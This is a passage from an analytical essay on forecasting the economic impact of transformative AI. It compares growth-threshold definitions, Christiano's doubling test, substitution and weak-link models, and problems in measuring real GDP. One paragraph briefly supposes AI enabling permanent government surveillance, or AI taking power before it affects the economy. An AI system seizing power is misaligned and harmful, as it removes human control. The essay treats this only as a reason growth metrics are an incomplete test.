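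Cotra's own standard is more demanding. She told Filan that a "virtual human" would be enough, meaning a model that can do anything a remote worker can, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thinks a transformative model could have gaps and be somewhat less capable overall, but doubts that one far below human level in many ways would qualify. Anyone arguing that the 2026 models qualify would have to show that they come close to this standard across most occupations, and so far the best evidence is about programming.

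### Other growth thresholds

Economists and forecasters have proposed several similar thresholds. Davidson, in a report for Coefficient Giving, calls growth explosive if world output grows by more than 30% a year, whatever the cause. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require world output, adjusted for inflation, to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They use output as statistical agencies measure it, provided that the agencies work at least as well as those of today's rich countries.

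The comparison with the previous peak excludes recoveries. If a war cut world output by 30% and it returned to its old level a year later, growth in the second year would be 43%. That exceeds Davidson's threshold, but Erdil and Besiroglu would not count it. Their version can also register a real boom slightly late. Suppose output falls from 100 to 80 in a slump, and AI then raises it by 35% a year. In the first year of the boom it reaches 108, which is only 8% above the old peak, so it doesn't pass the threshold until the second year.

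Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) propose a more recent definition in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, since published in *Communications of the ACM*. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and capital don't explain, so its growth roughly tracks improvements in technology and organization.

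| Definition | Quantity | Threshold | Actual or potential | Attribution to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, transformative AI | Growth of world output | Ten times the current rate, so 20–30% a year | Potential, if people use the AI wherever it is profitable | Required |
| Davidson for Coefficient Giving, explosive growth | Growth of world output | More than 30% a year | Actual | None |
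| Erdil and Besiroglu, explosive growth | Level of real world output | More than 130% of the previous peak | Actual, as agencies measure it | None |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, transformative AI | Growth of total factor productivity | At least 3–5 times the historical average | Actual | Required |

The productivity threshold is far lower than the others. If total factor productivity normally grows by about 1% a year, the threshold is 3 to 5%. In a textbook growth model where wages make up two-thirds of income, output per worker eventually grows one and a half times as fast as productivity, so it would grow by 4.5 to 7.5% a year and double every 10 to 16 years. AI that replaced workers outright could raise output faster, because wages would no longer make up two-thirds of income. AI that raised economic growth to 7% a year would be transformative by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition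 but not by Cotra's.

The definitions also differ in other cases. If a biotechnology breakthrough pushed growth to 35% with no help from AI, growth would be explosive without any transformative AI. Actual growth of 25% because of AI would meet Cotra's definition but not Davidson's or Erdil and Besiroglu's. Only Cotra's definition covers the model that stays in the laboratory. Two forecasters who give very different dates for "transformative AI" may therefore be using different definitions.

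*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead defines transformative AI by ability and treats faster growth as a likely consequence. Under its definition, transformative AI can do every economically valuable task better than people can, and would fully automate human labor "if implemented", which is another deployment clause. Growth could then rise toward the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30% a year. This is the same range as Cotra's, but here it is only a prediction, and the AI would still count as transformative if the prediction were wrong.

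### How the definition relates to the doubling test

Output doubles in 3.8 years at 20% annual growth and in 2.6 years at 30%, so Cotra's milestone is about as fast as Christiano's four-year doubling. In the doubling test, that doubling is an early stage of the acceleration. Cotra instead forecasts when growth will reach this pace, and her definition doesn't cover what happens afterward.

The doubling test separates paths A and B, although their growth is similar. If AI causes the acceleration, both reach Cotra's lower figure in year 3, when A grows by 20% and B by 25%, and pass her upper figure in year 4, when A grows by 35% and B by 45%. She would give transformative AI the same date on both paths, though one is a fast takeoff and the other a slow one. On path B, this milestone comes at least a year before the four-year doubling is complete. It could come even earlier on either path, because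 the AI might exist for some time before people use it widely enough to produce the growth.

A forecast of transformative AI by 2050 is therefore compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Growth could leap from 3% to 100% a year, skipping over Cotra's threshold, or it could stay near the threshold for several years, as it would in a slow takeoff.

### Is growth the right thing to measure?

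It can be hard to tell how much economic growth software has caused. By DeLong's estimates, the world economy grew nearly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, compared with slightly less than threefold between 1760 and 1840, and computers were essential to much of the later growth. One could argue that ordinary software has already brought about a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and so meets Karnofsky's rough definition.

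Existing software does not count as transformative under Cotra's ratio, because however much credit it deserves for recent growth, the growth rate is still about 3% and nothing has multiplied it by ten. Deciding how much credit software deserves becomes a problem again only once growth accelerates. A world economy growing at 30% would depend on chips, power stations, factories and robots as well as on AI, and growth would collapse if any one of them were missing. Software might even make up about the same share of the economy as it does now.

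The best way to decide whether AI caused the acceleration is to ask what was new. Cotra's thought experiment of dropping a model into the present world holds everything else fixed. Electricity was already there when growth was 3%, so it can't explain the jump, even though the jump depends on it. This test works less well if another major technology arrives at the same time, but Karnofsky's detailed definition only requires AI to be the most significant driver, or to be able to do the scientists' part in developing the technology that is. Capital's share of income should provide independent evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects it to approach 100% if machines replace workers throughout the economy, which should not happen in a boom that came from better medicine and left people in their jobs.

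The more serious objection is that AI could change who holds power, or how people live, without changing growth much. Suppose a government uses AI to watch all its citizens and makes its rule permanent, while world output grows by 1% a year for 150 years. Output more than quadruples, but it never doubles in less than about 70 years. Karnofsky's 2016 definition allows for this in its third description, but Cotra's growth version and the other rows of the table don't. The same goes for AI that takes power before it has much effect on the economy.

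The deployment clause partly answers the objection. An AI that could read every message in a country, interpret it and decide what to do could probably also do a great deal of ordinary office work. It might then qualify on its potential to raise growth, even if the government never used it for that. But the clause doesn't help with narrower systems. Karnofsky gives the example of a leap in surveillance made possible by reducing the labor needed to interpret large amounts of data, and says that whether it would be transformative depends on how things played out. Cotra concedes in a footnote to her report that AI could be transformative without making GDP behave as her definition describes. So the growth threshold is best read as a sufficient condition for what Karnofsky had in mind. It is reasonable to use it to date the arrival of AI that can replace most human work, but it is a bad test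 of whether AI has become politically dangerous.

One could add measures of political freedom or military power, like those in Muehlhauser's six charts, but people would then have to agree on how to weigh them. A growth threshold was attractive because it avoids that ambiguity.

Filan also pointed out to Cotra that a definition based on impact doesn't specify what the software does. She agreed that this is a drawback, but said the vagueness is partly deliberate because Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid arguments over whether AI would be one unified program or many, or whether it could feel or love. For forecasting, she considers a single trained model and estimates how much computation it would take to train. Her estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude, so this uncertainty affects her dates far more than whether the growth threshold is 20% or 30%.

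## When growing AI output would double world output

AI can improve steadily for years without much effect on total output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post from 2023, splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects the total until the two are nearly the same size. Within a few years after that, it makes up most of the total. GDP would show a fast takeoff even though the technology had improved gradually.

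An AI system can be impressive and still add only a fraction of a percent to world output, which undercuts part of the usual case for slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten presents Christiano's reasoning as partly common sense: anyone who can build something impressive this year could probably have built a slightly worse but still impressive version last year. That may well be true of AI, but it doesn't imply that the earlier version would add much to world output.

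A long reply to the post turned the argument into a calculation. Christiano apparently wrote the reply, since its writer refers to the doubling test as their own proposal.

### AI that replaces human work perfectly

Christiano supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Call human output H and hold it constant, and let AI output A multiply by r every year. Total output doubles over the next year if H + rA is twice H + A, so the first one-year doubling begins when

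A = H / (r − 2).

If r is 2 or less, world output never doubles in a year, because AI output at most doubles and the rest doesn't grow.

Four years before the one-year doubling begins, AI output is A/r⁴. Total output grows by a factor of (H + A) / (H + A/r⁴) over those four years, and takeoff is slow if that factor is at least 2.

| Yearly growth in AI output (r) | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the four years before | Four-year multiple | Takeoff |
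| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 2H | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 2.85 | slow |
| 3-fold | H | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 1.98 | fast, just |
| 4-fold | H/2 | 1%, 2%, 9%, 33% | 1.50 | fast |
| 10-fold | H/8 | 0%, 0%, 1%, 11% | 1.12 | fast |

The borderline is almost threefold growth (2.97). If human output grows by 3% a year instead of staying constant, it contributes 13% growth over the four years, and the borderline rises to about 3.2.

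The post is right that the effect comes late. If AI output triples each year, it is only about 1% of human output four years before the one-year doubling begins, and it adds 2 percentage points to growth in the following year, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. Growth then passes through 7%, 20% and 50%, so a borderline takeoff still has an intermediate phase, though there is hardly any if AI output grows tenfold each year.

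A follow-up comment in the same exchange describes a future in which AI's economic value doubles every year and world output first doubles within one year in 2033, going from $100 trillion to $200 trillion. The commenter finds this plausible and counts it as a slow takeoff. But at r = 2, growth approaches 100% a year without reaching it, so output would never quite double within a year. The comment's starting figure of $9 billion for AI's value also looks about ten times too low, since halving $100 trillion ten times gives $98 billion. The scenario is still a slow takeoff, because output completes a four-year doubling when AI output slightly exceeds human output.

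### What the replacement model leaves out

Christiano thought that AI output was already growing more than threefold a year in 2023. Taken at face value, the model would then predict a fast takeoff, but he expected the actual takeoff to be considerably slower.

Christiano's main reason is complementarity. If AI and people make each other more productive, their total output is larger than the sum of what each would produce alone, and AI has a noticeable effect sooner. He thinks complementarity is massive today and that even a modest amount would slow takeoff a lot. One source is horizon length, which is how long a task AI can complete without help. An AI that is good at hour-long tasks is worth more alongside people who can plan a year-long project. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that horizon length alone makes takeoff unambiguously slow.

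Suppose instead that total output is H + A + 2√(HA), where the last term is what people and AI gain by working together. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2. (The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, from zero if they are useful only in fixed proportions to infinity if they are perfect substitutes.) With this formula, the borderline moves from threefold growth to about 5.6-fold. At fourfold growth, output rises 2.7-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling, instead of 1.5-fold. The formula probably exaggerates the gain from working together, because AI work worth 1% of human output would already raise the total by 21%. But a much weaker effect would still turn a borderline case into a slow takeoff.

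Another participant in the exchange thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore, and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole job. If a person has to approve every step, an AI that works a hundred times faster spends most of its time waiting, so a firm gains most by taking people out of the process altogether. The participant calls this a crux and would expect a slow takeoff if they changed their mind. Christiano also sees plausible arguments that full automation has big advantages, but still expects some complementarity.

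He gives two further reasons to expect a slower takeoff. First, factories and computers take time to build, and AI research needs computers and large experimental training runs as well as researchers, so doubling the number of researchers won't double the rate of progress. Second, some of the recent growth in AI comes from rapidly rising investment. In Davidson's takeoff model, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, investors pay for larger training runs after seeing exciting demonstrations. Investment can't keep growing at the same pace once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

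Other considerations favor a fast takeoff. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might, because AI labor is more flexible and the work pays well. If half of all AI labor went into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The value of extra AI could also rise. Christiano thought adding AI systems brought very small economic returns in 2023, but would eventually bring returns at least as good as adding workers. As the returns improve, AI's economic value grows faster than the computing power behind it.

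So r may well change, and its value near the end matters most. Suppose AI output grows 2.5-fold a year until it reaches a tenth of human output, and fivefold a year after that because AI has taken over most AI research. Takeoff would have been slow if growth had stayed at 2.5-fold, but with the late speed-up, total output rises by only 33% in the four years before the one-year doubling, and takeoff is clearly fast. A forecaster who relied on a decade of correct measurements of r before the speed-up would have wrongly predicted a slow takeoff.

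When AI output would double world output also depends on how accountants value AI research. Christiano expects wages in AI research to reach at least ten and perhaps a hundred times the typical wage. Pricing the AI systems' research at those wages would make output rise earlier, though he doubts that AI companies would earn a large fraction of GDP before transformative AI. Valuing an hour of thinking equally in every field would make output rise later. He also imagines alien accountants who value everything on Earth by its future benefits, and thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely by their measure. No statistical office works that way, so the other methods are more relevant to forecasts of published figures.

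Christiano says he gave fast takeoff a 30% chance when he proposed the doubling test and would now give it 40–50%. Over the same period, he became less worried about the most abrupt scenarios, which skip the intermediate stages altogether. He puts those below 10%, depending on the exact definition. Almost all of his probability of a fast takeoff is in worlds close to the boundary with slow takeoff, which in the table above means growth of three- or fourfold, not tenfold.

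### How large will AI revenue get first?

Christiano thinks the biggest question is probably how much revenue general AI systems earn before transformative AI arrives. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considers a slow takeoff very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome depends strongly on how highly investors value AI's future. In 2023 he guessed that revenue was in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year.

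In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. If "billions" meant about $3 billion in 2023, revenue has since grown roughly threefold a year, which is within Christiano's range and very close to the borderline in his model. This revenue is still only about 0.08% of world output.

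If this revenue represents all AI output and human output stays at its 2026 level, tripling each year takes revenue past $10 trillion in autumn 2030, and the one-year doubling of world output begins around the start of 2033. The doubling begins in early 2031 if revenue quadruples each year, and in early 2035 if it grows 2.5-fold. From the same starting point, a slower takeoff therefore also comes later.

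Revenue of $100 billion doesn't settle Christiano's question, because the answer depends on revenue when transformative AI arrives. If it arrived in mid-2028, revenue tripling each year would have reached $900 billion, less than 1% of world output, and AI would probably go from there to dominating the economy too quickly for a four-year doubling. If it arrived in mid-2031, revenue would already be $24 trillion. A three-year difference in the arrival date therefore moves the forecast from one of Christiano's cases to the other. He similarly says that people who find slow takeoff hard to imagine mostly have trouble imagining transformative AI arriving in the 2030s instead of the 2020s, and he considers the 2030s most likely.

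It would be extraordinary for AI revenue to triple every year for another six years. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue growth started at 200% a year and fell by only a third with each doubling, it would be below 100% a year once revenue reached $400 billion, and about 14% a year at $10 trillion. In the replacement model, an economy with this slowdown never doubles in one year. But the ICONIQ data are weak evidence about the AI companies, which had already broken the pattern and grown faster than any other software company of their size.

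Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output. The two companies pay much of their revenue to suppliers of chips and electricity, other firms sell AI too, and customers may gain far more than they pay. When prices fall, a company can also deliver much more AI work for the same revenue.

### What could sustain explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu look to growth theory to explain why AI output would keep multiplying, which extrapolating revenue doesn't do. Investment can add machines but not workers, so the number of people limits growth. AI that can do most jobs would remove this limit, because investment could then add labor too. They give three arguments that explosive growth would follow.

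Increasing returns to scale are one possible source of accelerating growth. Doubling the number of workers and machines should roughly double output, and it also funds more research, which improves technology and raises output further. Ideas get harder to find, but research still adds about 0.32 to the exponent that links inputs to output, according to an estimate for the US economy. Growth then accelerates as long as production alone contributes more than 0.68. If production contributes a full 1, the total is 1.32, and the exponent B in the hyperbolic model of growth is at most about 0.32. Each doubling would then take at least 80% as long as the one before. A fast takeoff requires B to exceed 2. Increasing returns alone would produce a four-year doubling well before a one-year doubling, so a fast takeoff would have to come from the changeover to AI labor itself.

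Their next argument works even without technological progress. Suppose that hardware able to do one worker's job costs c dollars, and that the economy invests a share s of its output. Using US figures for capital and labor, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7).

They put c at about $15,000, based on the hardware prices of the time and an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Explosive growth would then need an investment share of about 20%, which is normal for a rich country. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Ten years of price declines would largely solve this problem, since hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

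The same model can be used for the doubling test. Its growth rate is proportional to c^(−0.7), where c is the cost of an AI worker, so growth speeds up as AI workers get cheaper. If the growth rate rises by a constant factor every year, takeoff is fast only when that factor is above about 1.9, which requires c to fall about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware prices alone fall about 1.3-fold a year, which gives a slow takeoff. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite an estimate that software efficiency in computer vision doubles every nine months. If similar software gains added to the hardware gains, c would fall about 3.3-fold a year and takeoff would be fast. This assumes that growth responds to lower costs immediately. Delays in building data centers would slow takeoff.

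The remaining argument is that automation could cause a one-time jump in output. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, and people and machines move to the other 10%. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. That is between six and seven doublings, so if the change took 25 years, output would double every four years on average. For output to double every year, the change would have to take less than seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the others because nobody knows what share of tasks would resist automation or how long the changeover would take. Supply is also limited, as they estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

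Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections and find none of them decisive. One is that governments could limit large training runs, keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to restrict training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such restrictions are unlikely to block explosive growth, because they would have to hold across much of the world for decades while the cost of training AI fell. They compare the restrictions to Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s on and Britain repealed by the 1840s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a government can keep AI out of its own hospitals without controlling its borders. A more serious objection is that shortages of land, energy or other inputs that investment can't quickly increase could limit growth.

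Another of their concerns is who would consume the extra output. A larger population produces more mainly because there are more people to feed and house. If AI systems' own consumption doesn't count toward world output, growth has to come from making people richer, which may be harder. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest people in their own country would multiply output many times without new technology.

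They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their estimate depends mostly on the assumption that AI can replace people across nearly all tasks. Economists who reject this assumption get very different results.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect growth to accelerate much more slowly. They model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.3. Tasks that machines can't yet do are weak links that limit output, however productive machines become at everything else.

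A formula from the paper shows how strong the effect is. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output multiplies by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating half of all human work, the cognitive half, which makes up about a third of GDP. Even with infinite productivity at those tasks, output rises by less than a fifth. If it took four years, growth would be about 4 to 5 percentage points a year higher than otherwise, a long way from a four-year doubling.

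"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition, because it means that displaced workers don't take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labor on those tasks would double and output would rise by about 48% instead, or exactly double if the elasticity were 0.5. So in this framework, automating cognitive work over four years could produce a four-year doubling, but only if the elasticity were higher than Jones and Tonetti prefer and displaced workers moved into other jobs remarkably smoothly.

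Their full simulation follows automation over time, including in research, so new ideas lead to more automation and automation leads to more ideas. They base it on US history since 1950, during which machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If AI continues that pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth is then 4.2% in 2020, just over 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

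*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a later presentation, has somewhat faster growth in the second version, with 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income per person goes from 3.2 times the old trend in 2040 to 23.5 times in 2050. Including growth in the trend itself, income rises roughly ninefold in ten years, so a four-year doubling must occur during the 2040s. A one-year doubling would come later. Jones and Tonetti approximate their fast simulation with a hyperbolic curve whose exponent B is about 1.06, which means a slow takeoff.

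In the slower version, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year, fast enough to double in four years, but it takes a very long time to reach that rate and never doubles in a single year. This result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. In a January 2026 draft, which used an elasticity of 0.5 and a larger gap between machines and people, Jones and Tonetti found that the historical pattern leads to an explosion. The near-term results hardly differ. AI raises income in 2060 by 19% over the old trend in the January draft and by 13% in the March one. The weak-link model is therefore more informative about the next few decades than about the distant future.

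Some evidence supports the low elasticity. Jones points out that a phone now has about 100 million times as many transistors as were available in the early 1970s, yet information technology still accounts for less than 5% of US output because falling prices offset most of the growth in quantity. Jones and Tonetti's measure of past automation is weaker. They asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, which they call their "heroic measurement."

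History may also be a poor guide because computers needed people to use them. In the NBER version of the paper, Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI systems can increasingly make that kind of decision. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that AI broke the old pattern of automation about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. It also argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show this change. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and world growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, with the remaining weak links being things like energy instead of human labor.

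Jones and Tonetti could accept much of this, since growth also explodes in their model once machines can do every task, but they disagree with Bayesian Investor about when that will happen. They think people will be needed for several more decades to rewire old buildings, run kindergartens and look after patients with dementia, while Bayesian Investor expects AI to overtake people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The evidence for rapid progress is much stronger for cognitive work than for physical work, so 2030 seems too early for robots to have spread through the economy, even if they exist by then. But a 30% growth rate in 2040 wouldn't imply a fast takeoff. The growth rate could get from 3% to 30% by rising about 18% (not 18 percentage points) each year, which is far too gradual to skip the four-year doubling.

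### A model with the feedback loop included

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI development and economic growth together. Investment in chips and research increases AI's effective computing power, which counts improvements in software as well as hardware. This lets AI do more tasks and do them more cheaply, which raises output. Part of that output then pays for more chips and research.

*GATE* gives no single prediction about a four-year doubling because users choose its settings, including how strongly tasks complement each other, how costly it is to expand chip production quickly and how much computing power full automation requires. If tasks substitute easily for each other and expansion is cheap, the simulated economy behaves more like the replacement model, and a fast takeoff is possible. If tasks are strong complements, weak links limit growth again, which favors a slow takeoff.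 High costs of rapid expansion also favor a slow takeoff, because an economy that can't quickly double its supply of chips and factories has to spread the acceleration over more years.

GATE also lets users choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labor force for good. In Jones and Tonetti's example, that choice made the difference between a rise of less than a fifth and one of nearly half. In reality, some people would presumably move and others would leave, but GATE doesn't include partial reallocation.

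Some simplifications probably make simulated growth too fast. By default, a single planner who knows the future decides all investment for the benefit of consumers. Real investors don't know when AI will be able to do a given job, and they don't capture all the benefits of the research they pay for, so they would be expected to invest less. Optional settings account for both problems. But GATE also omits technological progress unrelated to AI, which would add a little to growth every year.

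Investors who expect AI to be very profitable build data centers and chip factories before AI can do most jobs. This construction counts as output when it happens, so it brings some growth forward to the years before the one-year doubling, unless households cut their spending by the same amount. To make up a large part of a four-year doubling, though, construction would have to be vastly larger than the AI investment of 2026, which barely changed the IMF's growth forecast.

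## Whether real GDP would record an AI-driven acceleration

The growth models above treat output as a single quantity. Statistical offices calculate it by combining haircuts, electricity, software and millions of other goods and services, each weighted by how much people spend on it. If AI makes some of these almost free, the weights change. Real GDP could then show a large acceleration or hardly any, depending on what people then spend their money on.

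### Why a good that becomes almost free stops counting

Nearly all rich countries now compute real growth by chain-weighting, which averages the growth of all goods, weighting each by its current share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on a good, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real output.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that produces only apples and brass. At first people buy 3 units of each at $1 a unit. Then a new technique makes brass ten times cheaper and people buy 15 units of it, while nothing changes for apples. At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, so it triples. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or by only 36%. The US accounts use a formula popularized by the economist Irving Fisher, which takes the geometric mean of the two results:

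√(3 × 1.36) = 2.02.

By this formula, output slightly more than doubles. Now suppose the same thing happens to brass every year, with the price falling tenfold and the quantity rising fivefold.

| Year | Brass produced, as a multiple of the start | Brass's share of spending before the change | Growth of real output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 102% |
| 2 | 25 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 125 | 20% | 41% |
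| 4 | 625 | 11% | 23% |

Progress in brass-making never slows, but growth in real output fades as people spend less on brass. If this went on forever, real output would never exceed about 7.5 times its starting level. Output valued at the original prices would already be 313 times its starting level after four years.

A good's share of spending doesn't have to fall as the good gets cheaper. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, describes an economy of computers and oranges in which people always spend half their income on each. Production of computers grows by 10% a year and production of oranges doesn't grow at all. Chain-weighted growth stays at 5% a year because computers always have a weight of one half.

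An objection to the doubling test, made on an internet forum, relies on the same point. Suppose AI makes half of a basket of goods much cheaper and barely affects the other half. The objector says that measured output rises by nearly the same amount whether the first half becomes 10 times cheaper or 10,000 times cheaper, though these are very different worlds. A basket that used to cost $100 would cost $55 in the first case and just over $50 in the second, so $100 would buy about 1.8 or 2.0 baskets.

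This calculation assumes that people keep buying the two halves in fixed proportions. If they always spent half their money on the goods that got cheaper, as in Jones's example, output would rise 3.2-fold in one case and 100-fold in the other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the halves, it would rise 2.3-fold and 3.9-fold. The objection is therefore right if the goods AI improves are poor substitutes for the rest. Computing has behaved roughly this way, since its share of US output is still small after decades of falling prices.

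Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly measures growth in the goods that technology has revolutionized least, and that it would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump. This conclusion is too strong for chain-weighted GDP. In the example, the brass breakthrough raises output by 102% in the year it happens, and later price changes don't revise that figure. Chain-weighting does give less weight to further progress in a good that is already cheap, but a sudden abundance of something people spend a lot on would still show up clearly at least once.

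One commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* defends the standard method, arguing that real GDP gives each improvement about the right weight over a short period, because prices reflect how much buyers value a little more of each good, but that it can't measure how much better life is now than in 1960. This seems correct, but a period is only "short" in this sense if prices and quantities change little during it, which would not be true of a year in which output doubles.

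### A better future with slower growth

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argued in February 2025 that measured growth could stay slow even if machines did every job. His essay *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) develops the argument with an example of an economy that at first produces only food. Food output grows by 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1% a year.

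People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But GDP growth is now an average of 5% for food and 1% for quartets, weighted by spending. As food becomes plentiful, people value extra food less and spend a larger share of their money on quartets, which remain scarce. Growth is 3% when quartets take half of all spending and 1.4% when they take nine-tenths. In the long run it approaches 1%.

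Real GDP would track well-being properly if everyone had the same tastes and spent their money in the same proportions however rich they became. Economists call such preferences homothetic. People's preferences aren't homothetic, since a billionaire spends a far smaller share on basic calories than someone who is starving. Trammell and Jones (2026) say in *When GDP Misleads* that economists have understood this problem since the 1970s but commonly ignore it.

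Without homothetic preferences, real GDP also depends on the order in which the supplies of different goods grow. Suppose people spend 80% of their money on food and 20% on quartets. Once they have twice as much food, its share drops to 40%. Having more quartets doesn't change the shares. Over four years the supply of each good doubles, one in the first year and the other in the fourth.

| | Food doubles first | Quartets double first |
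| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple in year 1 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| Multiple in year 4 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| Real output after four years | 2.27 | 1.73 |
| Four-year doubling? | yes | no |

Both timelines begin and end with the same goods, but only one includes a four-year doubling. If food doubles first, spending has already moved to quartets by the time their supply doubles, so the increase gets more weight in real GDP. Trammell, who said in an interview with Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity," also gives a case in which quartets appear, lower the growth rate for some years and then vanish. People end up with what they would have had if nobody had invented quartets, but real GDP is lower.

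This is hard to square with how useful GDP seems to be. People usually live better in high-GDP countries than in low-GDP ones, in booms than in recessions, and in later decades than in earlier ones. Trammell accepts these correlations but denies that they help much in judging which of several possible futures would be better. He imagines a long list of potential inventions, where the supply of the first grows by 5% a year, the second by (5/2)%, the third by (5/3)%, and so on. If people invent the first n, long-run growth is (5/n)%. Each extra invention improves life but lowers long-run growth. Even so, the countries with higher GDP at any given time are more prosperous, because they can afford more of the goods that exist, and later decades are richer than earlier ones. People in that world therefore could not learn from past data that faster growth was a bad sign.

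Output of new goods does not always grow more slowly than output of old ones. Production of semiconductors, a fairly recent invention, has grown far faster than that of musical performances. Trammell offers two reasons why growth might still be slower in a future with more variety. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and producers may take longer to expand output of something they have only just learned to make.

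New goods can hold down real GDP growth even if the supply of every good eventually grows explosively. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are now free and unlimited, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In Trammell's model, each good in turn becomes free and unlimited, spending shifts to goods that are still scarce, and real GDP growth stays constant. Unlike the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model, this obstacle doesn't require that there always be tasks machines can't do.

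The argument shows that slow measured growth is compatible with extraordinary technology, but not that slow growth is likely. In 2025 Trammell considered it a real and neglected reason to expect slow growth after full automation, but not a very strong one. He still finds the case for explosive growth powerful, because robots that build more robots could expand output enormously. Octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, so he takes growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate as a natural central case for a fully automated economy. But he is very unsure, and the middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from 10 times to a trillion times today's rate.

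He also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Together with the lowest quarter of his estimates for full automation, this makes it about even odds that growth never peaks above ten times its current rate, or roughly 30% a year. He counts only a peak that lasts while output grows at least tenfold. By these odds, the world economy is slightly more likely than not never to settle into one-year doublings, which need growth of 100% a year. Most of that probability comes from goods in fixed supply, though, rather than from slow-growing new inventions.

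### An AI economy that GDP hardly shows

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how fast US production of AI has been growing. They use the electricity consumption of AI data centers and the power draw of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by rental prices to get total spending on AI computing. A separate estimate from chip sales gives a similar result once they adjust for its worldwide coverage.

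They then adjust for quality, assuming that half of the computing goes to running models and half to research and training. For running models, they track the lowest price of a given level of benchmark performance. The price per word fragment falls by 97% a year, but answers also become about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price falls by about 94%. A dollar therefore buys roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

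| US AI production | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted output | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Quality-adjusted output grew about 24-fold each year. Korinek and McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* attributes more of this growth to better algorithms than to better chips or more data centers.

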